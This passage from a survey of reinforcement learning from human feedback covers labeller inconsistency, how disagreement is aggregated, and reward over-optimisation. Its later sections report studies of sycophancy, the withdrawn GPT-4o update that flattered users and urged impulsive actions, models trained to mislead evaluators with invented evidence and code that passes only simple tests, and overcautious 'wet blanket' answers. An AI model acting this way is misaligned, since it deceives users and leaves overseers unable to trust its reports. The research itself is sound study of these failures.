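Ignoring ties, at least two different explanations fit an agreement rate of 68 per cent. People might lean towards one answer in every comparison but choose it only 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have a firm preference in 36 per cent of comparisons and guess in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on the weak preferences in the first case, but in the second, nearly two-thirds of the judgements are non-attitudes.

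Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger test on a harder subject, asking 404 people over three to five sessions which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. On repeated cases, people departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Someone who departs from their usual choice one time in five will give the same answer twice on 68 per cent of repeated cases, so the two experiments' results are compatible.

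Some participants relied on fewer considerations in later sessions. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered most to them. A developer should ignore a change caused by tiredness but respect one that came from reflection. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't reveal which of these caused the change.

Other judgements are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and no repeated rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Group results can be steady too. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about adverts in chatbots' answers, and random halves of the data gave nearly the same overall result, with a reliability of about 0.97.

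This supports the common reply that individual inconsistencies average out, but that is only true of random errors, not errors that raters share. If milder wording makes most people underrate the danger of a request, both halves of the data will contain the same mistake.

### How the task affects the answer

Pay per task and tight time limits, described earlier, both encourage labellers to judge answers at a glance.

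de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 paid participants read pairs of answers. The text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it. People often skipped the ends of answers, especially of the one they rejected, so a labeller could easily miss a wrong drug dose in the last paragraph.

Participants who read more slowly or went back and forth between the answers disagreed with others more often. The most likely reason is that those comparisons were harder. If so, time limits interfere most with the judgements that need the most thought, and a company that treats hesitation as poor work will penalise people for taking difficult cases seriously.

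The interface can also force people to express opinions they don't have. A labeller with no "unsure" button must pick a side, and one using a 100-point scale must give a precise score even to a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that carries no penalty, realistic time limits, and separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and completeness. For greetings, they suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

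### Removing inconsistent labellers

Developers have good reason to drop raters who click at random, because those clicks dilute everyone else's judgements, but inconsistent ratings are weak evidence of carelessness. A nurse who has watched patients die in pain, and whose church opposes assisted dying, may rate a neutral answer about it highly one week and poorly the next. Removing people like her would leave mostly raters with settled views and make the public look more certain than it is. Someone working in a second language may also score two versions of a request differently because the wordings mean different things to them.

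Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested common filters for bad labellers on two datasets where other checks had already identified them. The filters often removed honest labellers who disagreed with the rest. Most bad labellers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer randomly. Removing more than about 5 per cent of labellers pushed the average ratings further from those of the honest labellers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) calls this kind of cleaning a "secondary site of erasure", after exclusions earlier in data collection.

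The filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested mainly compare labellers with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues propose comparing each labeller's judgements with that person's earlier ones, which is fairer to someone who consistently holds an unusual view. But it wouldn't catch a labeller who marks everything "harmless" without reading it.

Judging a labeller fairly also takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 for each person. Suppose a company gives everyone 20 repeats and drops those who agree with themselves less than 70 per cent of the time. A labeller whose true rate is 80 per cent still has about a 9 per cent chance of being dropped through bad luck, and could lose their income.

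After the three-day test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 "much better" judgements for its reward model, out of 673 in which people had preferred one answer. Leaving out the weaker preferences gave a clearer signal, but it also removed the evidence that people often had only a slight preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues advise reviewing cases before excluding anyone, and say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measures produces better reward models. A cautious developer could start by checking whether many labellers waver on the same item, which would point to a problem with the item. It could then set aside individual ratings before considering dropping a labeller. In the researchers' example, repeating 5 per cent of a $5,000 project for these checks adds $250 to the cost.

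### Which uses of ratings survive

Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to abandon human feedback. They accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Ratings remain a reasonable way to teach a model to follow instructions, stay on topic and avoid obvious mistakes. Ratings are also useful when labellers apply a company's written policy, which doesn't require a preference of their own.

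Ratings provide much weaker support for the claim that a model shares people's values on subjects such as assisted dying. A developer that makes this claim should at least show that people give similar answers later and when the question is worded differently, and that they were allowed to say they didn't know.

Elections count the votes of undecided people without testing whether they would vote the same way next week, but voters know they are making a decision, have time to think about it and, in most countries, can abstain. A labeller who enters a number just to reach the next task hasn't made that kind of decision about how a model should behave. A developer that wants labellers' decisions to have authority should tell them what they are deciding, give them time to discuss it, and not exclude people for having mixed feelings.

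## How disagreement is combined into one score

Labellers can disagree even when their preferences are settled and well considered. A developer who trains one reward model on all their comparisons combines those preferences into a single score, often without choosing a rule for doing so.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. A chatbot trained on users' feedback learns to leave the grant out. This saves most users a little reading, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go.

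Suppose 100 students act as labellers and compare two answers about paying for university. Answer A leaves out a grant that answer B explains. Compared with B, A is better by 1 unit for each of 60 better-off students and worse by 5 units for each of 40 poorer students. If gains and losses can be added across people, which some philosophers dispute, A is worse overall by 40 × 5 − 60 × 1 = 140 units. But if each student picks the answer that is better for them, A wins by 60 votes to 40, and the fitted reward is higher for A by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

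### Strength of feeling and the minority's share

The students' choices don't show how strongly they feel. A click for B is recorded the same way whether the student stands to lose 5 or 0.05.

Most of the minority's share disappears later, when the developer trains the language model to score highly. If the model starts by giving A and B equally often, the exact solution to the penalised objective makes the odds of A equal to exp(0.41/β). At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to one, so the model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. The table shows the average effect on each student, compared with always giving B.

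| Training | How often the model gives A | Each better-off student | Each poorer student | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 98% | +0.98 | −4.91 | −1.38 |
| β = 1 | 60% | +0.60 | −3.00 | −0.84 |
| Always give B | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting one of these losses does not correct the other. At β = 1 the model keeps the 60–40 split, but the average student is still worse off than with B. If the reward model measured average benefit instead, B would score 1.4 higher, and at β = 0.1 the odds in favour of B would be more than a million to one. The 60 better-off students would then almost never get the answer they prefer. That may be fair when they lose so little, but the developer should make that choice deliberately.

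*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model give each answer as often as labellers chose it. The penalty is meant for questions of opinion and would be unsuitable for arithmetic, because if 40 per cent of labellers chose a wrong sum, the model would learn to give that sum 40 per cent of the time.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each comparison before fitting the reward model. This discards the minority's share, so a 60–40 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label.

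### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet three conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B
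- the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two
- the collective ranking has no cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A

Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all three conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always decides the outcome. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this result to RLHF and concludes that any voting rule meeting these conditions would give one person all the power over an AI system.

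Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two answers, where a majority vote meets every condition. With three or more, a developer can relax a condition, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to a large literature on what happens then. The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings, so a developer who measures how strongly people prefer an answer has more information to work with. And a chatbot, unlike a parliament passing a law, can give different people different answers. Developers still have to decide which condition to give up, but they can have good reasons for preferring one method to another.

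### How a third answer can change the winner

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning violates the condition that the ranking of two answers should depend only on people's views of those two. With enough data and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average share of labellers who prefer an answer to each of its rivals.

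Suppose the developer adds answer C, a clumsy version of B that also explains the grant. Everyone prefers B to C. The better-off students like A best, and the poorer students like it least.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now wins, with a fitted reward about 0.31 higher than A's, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. If C had been a clumsy version of A, A would have won by 80 per cent to 40. The candidate answers usually come from a language model, so whose preference wins can depend partly on what the model happens to generate.

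Halpern and colleagues explain that this is a practical problem because models often produce many near-copies of an answer. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must still decide how similar two answers have to be to count as close.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Here that helps the poorer students, but critics say it can also reward blandness. It also tends to give strong feelings too little weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this isn't always bad, because a model that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

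Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the Bradley–Terry model and many related models can fail basic social choice conditions. A reward model fits all its comparisons with the same parameters, so it may get one pair wrong to fit the others better. In extreme cases it can rank A above B when every labeller prefers B, though the proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

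### How far a model can fall short of average welfare

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which answer is best on average. Pooling people's comparisons works well if they differ only by random noise that affects every answer in the same way, but it can fail when one group has much more at stake than others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible shortfall. They place each person's benefit from an answer between 0 and 1 and define:

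distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit from the trained model, in the worst case

To put the university example on this scale, we give each student's worse answer a benefit of 0 and divide the stakes by 5. Answer A then has an average benefit of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and B has 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. A model that always gives A achieves less than a third of the benefit it could achieve by always giving B, which is 3.3 times as large.

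Gölz and colleagues assume that people sometimes choose the option that is worse for them, but do so less often when more is at stake. In their model, a higher value of s means more consistent choices. At s = 5, a better-off student picks A 73 per cent of the time, while a poorer student picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. B wins because A gets only 44 per cent of the votes. At s = 15, A gets 57 per cent and wins. Some inconsistency therefore helps the vote reflect how much is at stake, because people with little at stake split their votes more evenly. A developer who drops inconsistent labellers may lose this information.

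If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. This is about 2.5 at s = 5. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of standard RLHF is never more than the square of that figure, or 6.4. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare it has no limit at all.

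A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. It trains a model without scoring answers, so that labellers would prefer the model's answers to those of any rival model at least half the time. When preferences form a cycle, it mixes several answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends this approach partly because it follows the majority's will. That wouldn't help the poorer students, because Nash learning always gives A if everyone picks their favourite and there is no penalty.

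These are worst cases. They show that a method can fail badly, but not how far any released model falls short.

### Labellers who misreport their preferences

A Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, B beats A by 70 per cent to 60. If 21 of the better-off students falsely say they prefer C to B, B's count falls to 59.5 per cent and A wins.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic labeller can make the outcome of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, any method that never rewards lying achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of labellers (1 per cent with 100 labellers).

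Their partial remedy is to estimate each labeller's preferences separately, treat the estimates cautiously and use the median, which a labeller can barely change by exaggerating. But the median student in the university example is one of the better-off students and mildly prefers A, so the method would choose A however much the poorer students stood to lose.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result for choices between two answers. If the developer draws a labeller at random for each question and follows that person's choice, nobody gains by lying. In their model, ordinary pooled training has the same effect on people's welfare as this lottery if the trained model answers in proportion to the votes.

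The lottery would choose A 60 per cent of the time. It does worst when a few people care a lot and most people mildly disagree with them. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found that it lost only a limited part of the possible welfare. This suggests that conflicts as lopsided as the university example don't dominate those datasets. However, the researchers inferred how strongly people felt from their choices rather than asking them.

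None of this shows that paid labellers actually misreport for political ends. The risk seems greater when volunteers or campaign groups supply the feedback.

It also complicates the simplest way to learn how strongly people feel, which is to ask them. A developer could ask students how much it would matter if an answer left out the grant, but the students might exaggerate if strong feelings counted for more. Halpern and colleagues describe less direct methods. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person give enough information about the mix of views to optimise for any measure of welfare, but one doesn't. The time someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

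### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024) train a language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. They start with one reward model for each group and assign each labeller to the reward model that best predicts their choices. They then refit the reward models and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, they find the group with the lowest score and adjust the model to raise that group's score.

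The result depends on which outcome counts as zero for each group. If B counts as zero for everyone, the method always gives B, because any use of A would push the poorer students below zero. The method keeps an even mix of A and B if that mix counts as zero, since moving towards either answer would put one group below zero. We can't tell from comparisons which zero point is right, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

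Chakraborty and colleagues first showed why a single reward model fails by having GPT-4 play labellers from two groups with conflicting tastes. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42 per cent, worse than guessing.

They then compared trained language models with the model they had started from. After ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, the smaller group preferred the new model's answers 45 per cent of the time. With their method the figure was 60 per cent, and the result for the larger group also improved slightly. GPT-4 also judged these results, on only 50 prompts. The groups were unusually distinct, and real labellers may not divide as clearly.

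The method needs several reward models, and *MPO* (2025) describes the training as unstable and expensive. The method also gives great power to any group that scores badly, however small, so a group that disliked every useful answer could keep the model from improving for everyone else.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer maximises average welfare but sets a floor below which nobody may fall. They tested this on data from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Under ordinary training, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A floor prevented this, but raising it lowered average welfare, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people.

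### Modelling the spread of views

To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. An accurate range for answer A would put most students' scores slightly above those for B and the rest far below. The developer could then judge each answer by the low end of its range, which would favour B.

They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, some of which rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labelling which were which. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores, and rated answers by the bottom 1 per cent of that range, did so 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. When the new model didn't focus on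 the low end, it scored the harmful answer higher 32 per cent of the time, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range.

A cautious rule gives the most weight to whoever objects most strongly. This could protect the poorer students, but it could also mark down a plain explanation of contraception because a few labellers hated it. Votes on A and B alone also can't show that the poorer students lose 5 rather than 1, so the reward model would have to learn that from other comparisons.

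*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead proposes keeping several reward models whose combined choices match the labellers' split. Five models would be enough for the example, with three preferring A and two preferring B. The developer could show users both answers or pick a reward model at random each time. This method preserves the minority's share but still doesn't account for the difference between losing 5 and losing 1.

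### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new case. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The software repeatedly fills the seats with matching labellers, predicts their verdicts and combines the predictions.

In the university example, a jury of twelve that roughly matched the labellers would have seven better-off students and five poorer ones, and would choose A. The verdict would change to B if two of the better-off students' seats went to poorer students, or if each poorer student's vote had more than one and a half times the weight of a better-off student's. Coyne thinks such weighting may be justified when labellers provide evidence or have authority, but probably not when they merely extend the developer's judgement.

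Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for a system that detects toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the existing data implied. Using these juries changed 14 per cent of the system's decisions. The study didn't test chatbot training, where answers are longer and harder to judge.

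A jury makes the developer's choice visible, which is a clear advantage over pooling. But it favours the people the developer seats, and the developer has to store personal details about labellers to fill the seats. The jurors also never see the new case or hear one another's reasons.

### Personalising answers

A chatbot could also give A to the better-off students and B to the poorer ones. Compared with giving everyone B, this produces a total gain of 60, more than any single answer can.

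Halpern and colleagues explain that training a separate model for each user would take too much data. Researchers instead describe each user by a few numbers, estimate those numbers from a handful of choices and use them to adjust a shared model.

Mistakes cost the poorer students more. If the chatbot misjudges a share e of each group, the total gain over giving everyone B is:

60 × (1 − e) − 40 × 5 × e = 60 − 260e

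Personalising is better than giving everyone B only if the chatbot misjudges fewer than about 23 per cent of students. To personalise, the chatbot also has to learn something about their family income, which some may not want to reveal. Methods of counting votes can choose only among the existing answers, so a developer might do better to write a fourth that mentions the grant in one sentence and offers to explain it.

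Personalisation favours the user, even when the answer affects other people. Someone who believes that their partner deserves to be hit may give high ratings to answers that agree, and a model that adapts to those ratings could confirm the belief. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people get and reinforce what they already think. They give no measurements, so the size of this risk is unclear. A sensible limit would be to adapt tone, detail and examples to each user but keep factual claims and protections for other people the same for everyone.

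### A narrower range of answers

Training can also make less popular answers rare even when nobody objects to them. For example, the models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nearly always gave the same advice on dilemmas that split people evenly. Halpern and colleagues cite other research in which preference training reduced the variety of models' answers. They explain that stronger optimisation makes a model favour a few high-scoring answers.

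*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) measured how far training can amplify a shared preference. The researchers ended each answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 labellers who tended to favour certain names. Given two otherwise equal answers, an average labeller would have picked the one with the favoured kind of name about 73 per cent of the time. The model used both kinds equally before direct preference optimisation, but afterwards it gave the favoured kind a probability of 96 per cent.

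Their remedy estimates each labeller's bias separately from the quality of the answers, and it removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift. With real labellers, ordinary training made answers longer, and the remedy removed about half the increase. But the developer must first name the feature that counts as a bias. Votes alone can't show whether labellers chose longer answers out of habit or because the extra detail was useful.

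Less variety is harmless in arithmetic, but matters more in fiction or advice. It can also make a mistake harder to correct, because developers often collect new comparisons from the current model's own answers. If the model gives A 98 per cent of the time, two answers to the same question will include both A and B about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent before training. The poorer students would then rarely get a chance to vote for B. A developer can avoid this by deliberately generating different answers for labellers to compare, as the Community Alignment researchers did.

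## What a model learns when it is rewarded for approval

Nearly all labellers share some preferences, and a rule for settling disagreements between labellers won't correct those preferences. Most people like to hear that they're right, trust a confident tone and don't check every line of a long answer. Training on their approval can make a model more likely to give answers that exploit these habits, even if nobody at the company wants that.

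### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for feedback on her plan for a café, and her forecast leaves out the rent. One answer points this out, another just praises the plan, and 56 of 100 labellers pick the praise. As in the university example, training would amplify this small majority. At β = 0.1, a model that started out evenly split between the two answers would end up praising the plan about 92 per cent of the time.

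Approval can reward several different faults:

| Fault | In the café example | Why a labeller might prefer it | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | The answer calls the plan excellent | It is pleasant to read | Asking whether the praise is deserved |
| Confident error | It gives the wrong tax threshold without hedging | It sounds expert | Looking up the threshold |
| Padding | It adds two pages of general advice on cafés | It looks thorough | Asking which parts help |
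| Hidden fault | It supplies a spreadsheet that shows a profit because a formula skips the rent | The totals look right | Checking the formula |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. It includes flattering users and dropping a correct answer when they object. A labeller can resist flattery by being wary of it, but being wary won't help them find an error in a spreadsheet.

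### Reward over-optimisation

A high score can be misleading either because the reward model wrongly predicted what labellers would like or because labellers like something bad. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the damage from wrong predictions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model's score and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

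Both scores rose at first. After a while the true score fell while the predicted one kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true gain followed these formulas:

reinforcement learning: true gain = d × (a − b × log d)

best-of-n sampling: true gain = d × (a − b × d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The numbers a and b depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-n, the true gain peaks at distance d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Optimising beyond the point where the gain returns to zero leaves the model worse than it was at the start. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

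Random error explains part of the shortfall. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the expected quality of an answer that scores two points above average is only one point above average. But this kind of error would only slow the improvement. Since true quality fell, the reward model's errors must have followed some other pattern. For example, it may have overrated answers unlike those in its training data.

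Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the true quality reached at a given distance from it. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

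The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the decline in quality under reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline, so padding can't be the whole explanation.

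In these experiments, the large reward model's scores were correct by definition. Real labellers can be wrong, and a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would also reward answers they approved by mistake.

### Agreement in the preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) looked for such mistakes in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the researchers replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 per cent, even when the user claimed to be unsure.

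They then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used the features to predict which answer the labeller had chosen. The statistical model was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, roughly the size of the lean in the café example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though labellers also rewarded truthfulness.

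In another test, which used 266 common misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder subjects. This was a severe test, because the workers had no internet access and the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

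The effect on the finished model was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' opinions and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The study shows that human feedback sometimes rewarded sycophancy and failed to remove it, but not that feedback was the only cause.

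### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people worse at spotting its errors. They trained two open models with seven billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

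Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Correct verdicts earned them more money. The researchers compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling the evaluators which were which.

| Task | What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
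|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A high score from a reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading | A high score from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more correct. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote. In one case, its program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58 per cent but had a fault that evaluators could easily find.

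The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. A developer who judged these models by asking similar people for their opinions would have recorded an improvement.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback, because the researchers simulated the feedback. They had noticed that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing simple tests. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The fault therefore lay in the reward, not in reinforcement learning itself. Nobody told either model to mislead people. However, the study covered only small models on two tasks, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

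### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In response to the behaviour, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

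The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report training a version without the new ratings, so exactly how much they contributed is unknown.

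User approval had helped train the model, and OpenAI then treated further approval as evidence that the training had worked when it decided to release the update. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went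 wrong.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Newer models are still sycophantic, though the problem is probably not getting worse. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. On a set of two-sided questions about language research, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7 per cent of the time. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6 per cent. With instructions to put accuracy before agreement, it scored 81.9 per cent, so it had often abandoned correct answers when challenged.

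Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, the company's term for answers that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer can overcorrect for sycophancy, and someone with a good café plan loses out if the chatbot finds fault with everything.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. But numbers from different studies are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement substantially changed the results. It also warns that studies often rely on automated judges that nobody has checked against people's perceptions.

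Sycophancy also depends on the information a model is given about the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta placed a profile of the user before each question. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points without any further training.

### How flattering answers affect people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. After one conversation, those with the flattering chatbot felt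 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In a related experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI instead of a person made no significant difference.

Some effects last beyond one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, people with an affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 500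 people tried unlabelled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to cite how well it understood them rather than the quality of its advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The researchers think that people learned something from the advice and allowed for its bias.

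These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with none. A biased adviser can be better than no adviser and worse than an honest one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, it did less to bring people closer together. The subject may matter too, since people probably find it easier to take unwelcome advice about investments than about a quarrel with a sister.

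The evidence on what users want is also mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Naveed and Fain had about 400 people discuss policy or improve an email with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one, but rated the deliberately flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. People may want some validation, but not unlimited validation. A developer who followed these ratings would still reject the version that put accuracy first.

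### Deception without intent

Thomas Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) takes the common philosophical view that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to believe something false. On this view, a chatbot that praises the café plan deceives nobody unless it has intentions, and whether it does is disputed. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more broadly, as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Flattery learned from ratings fits this definition, because the model praises the plan whether or not the plan is good.

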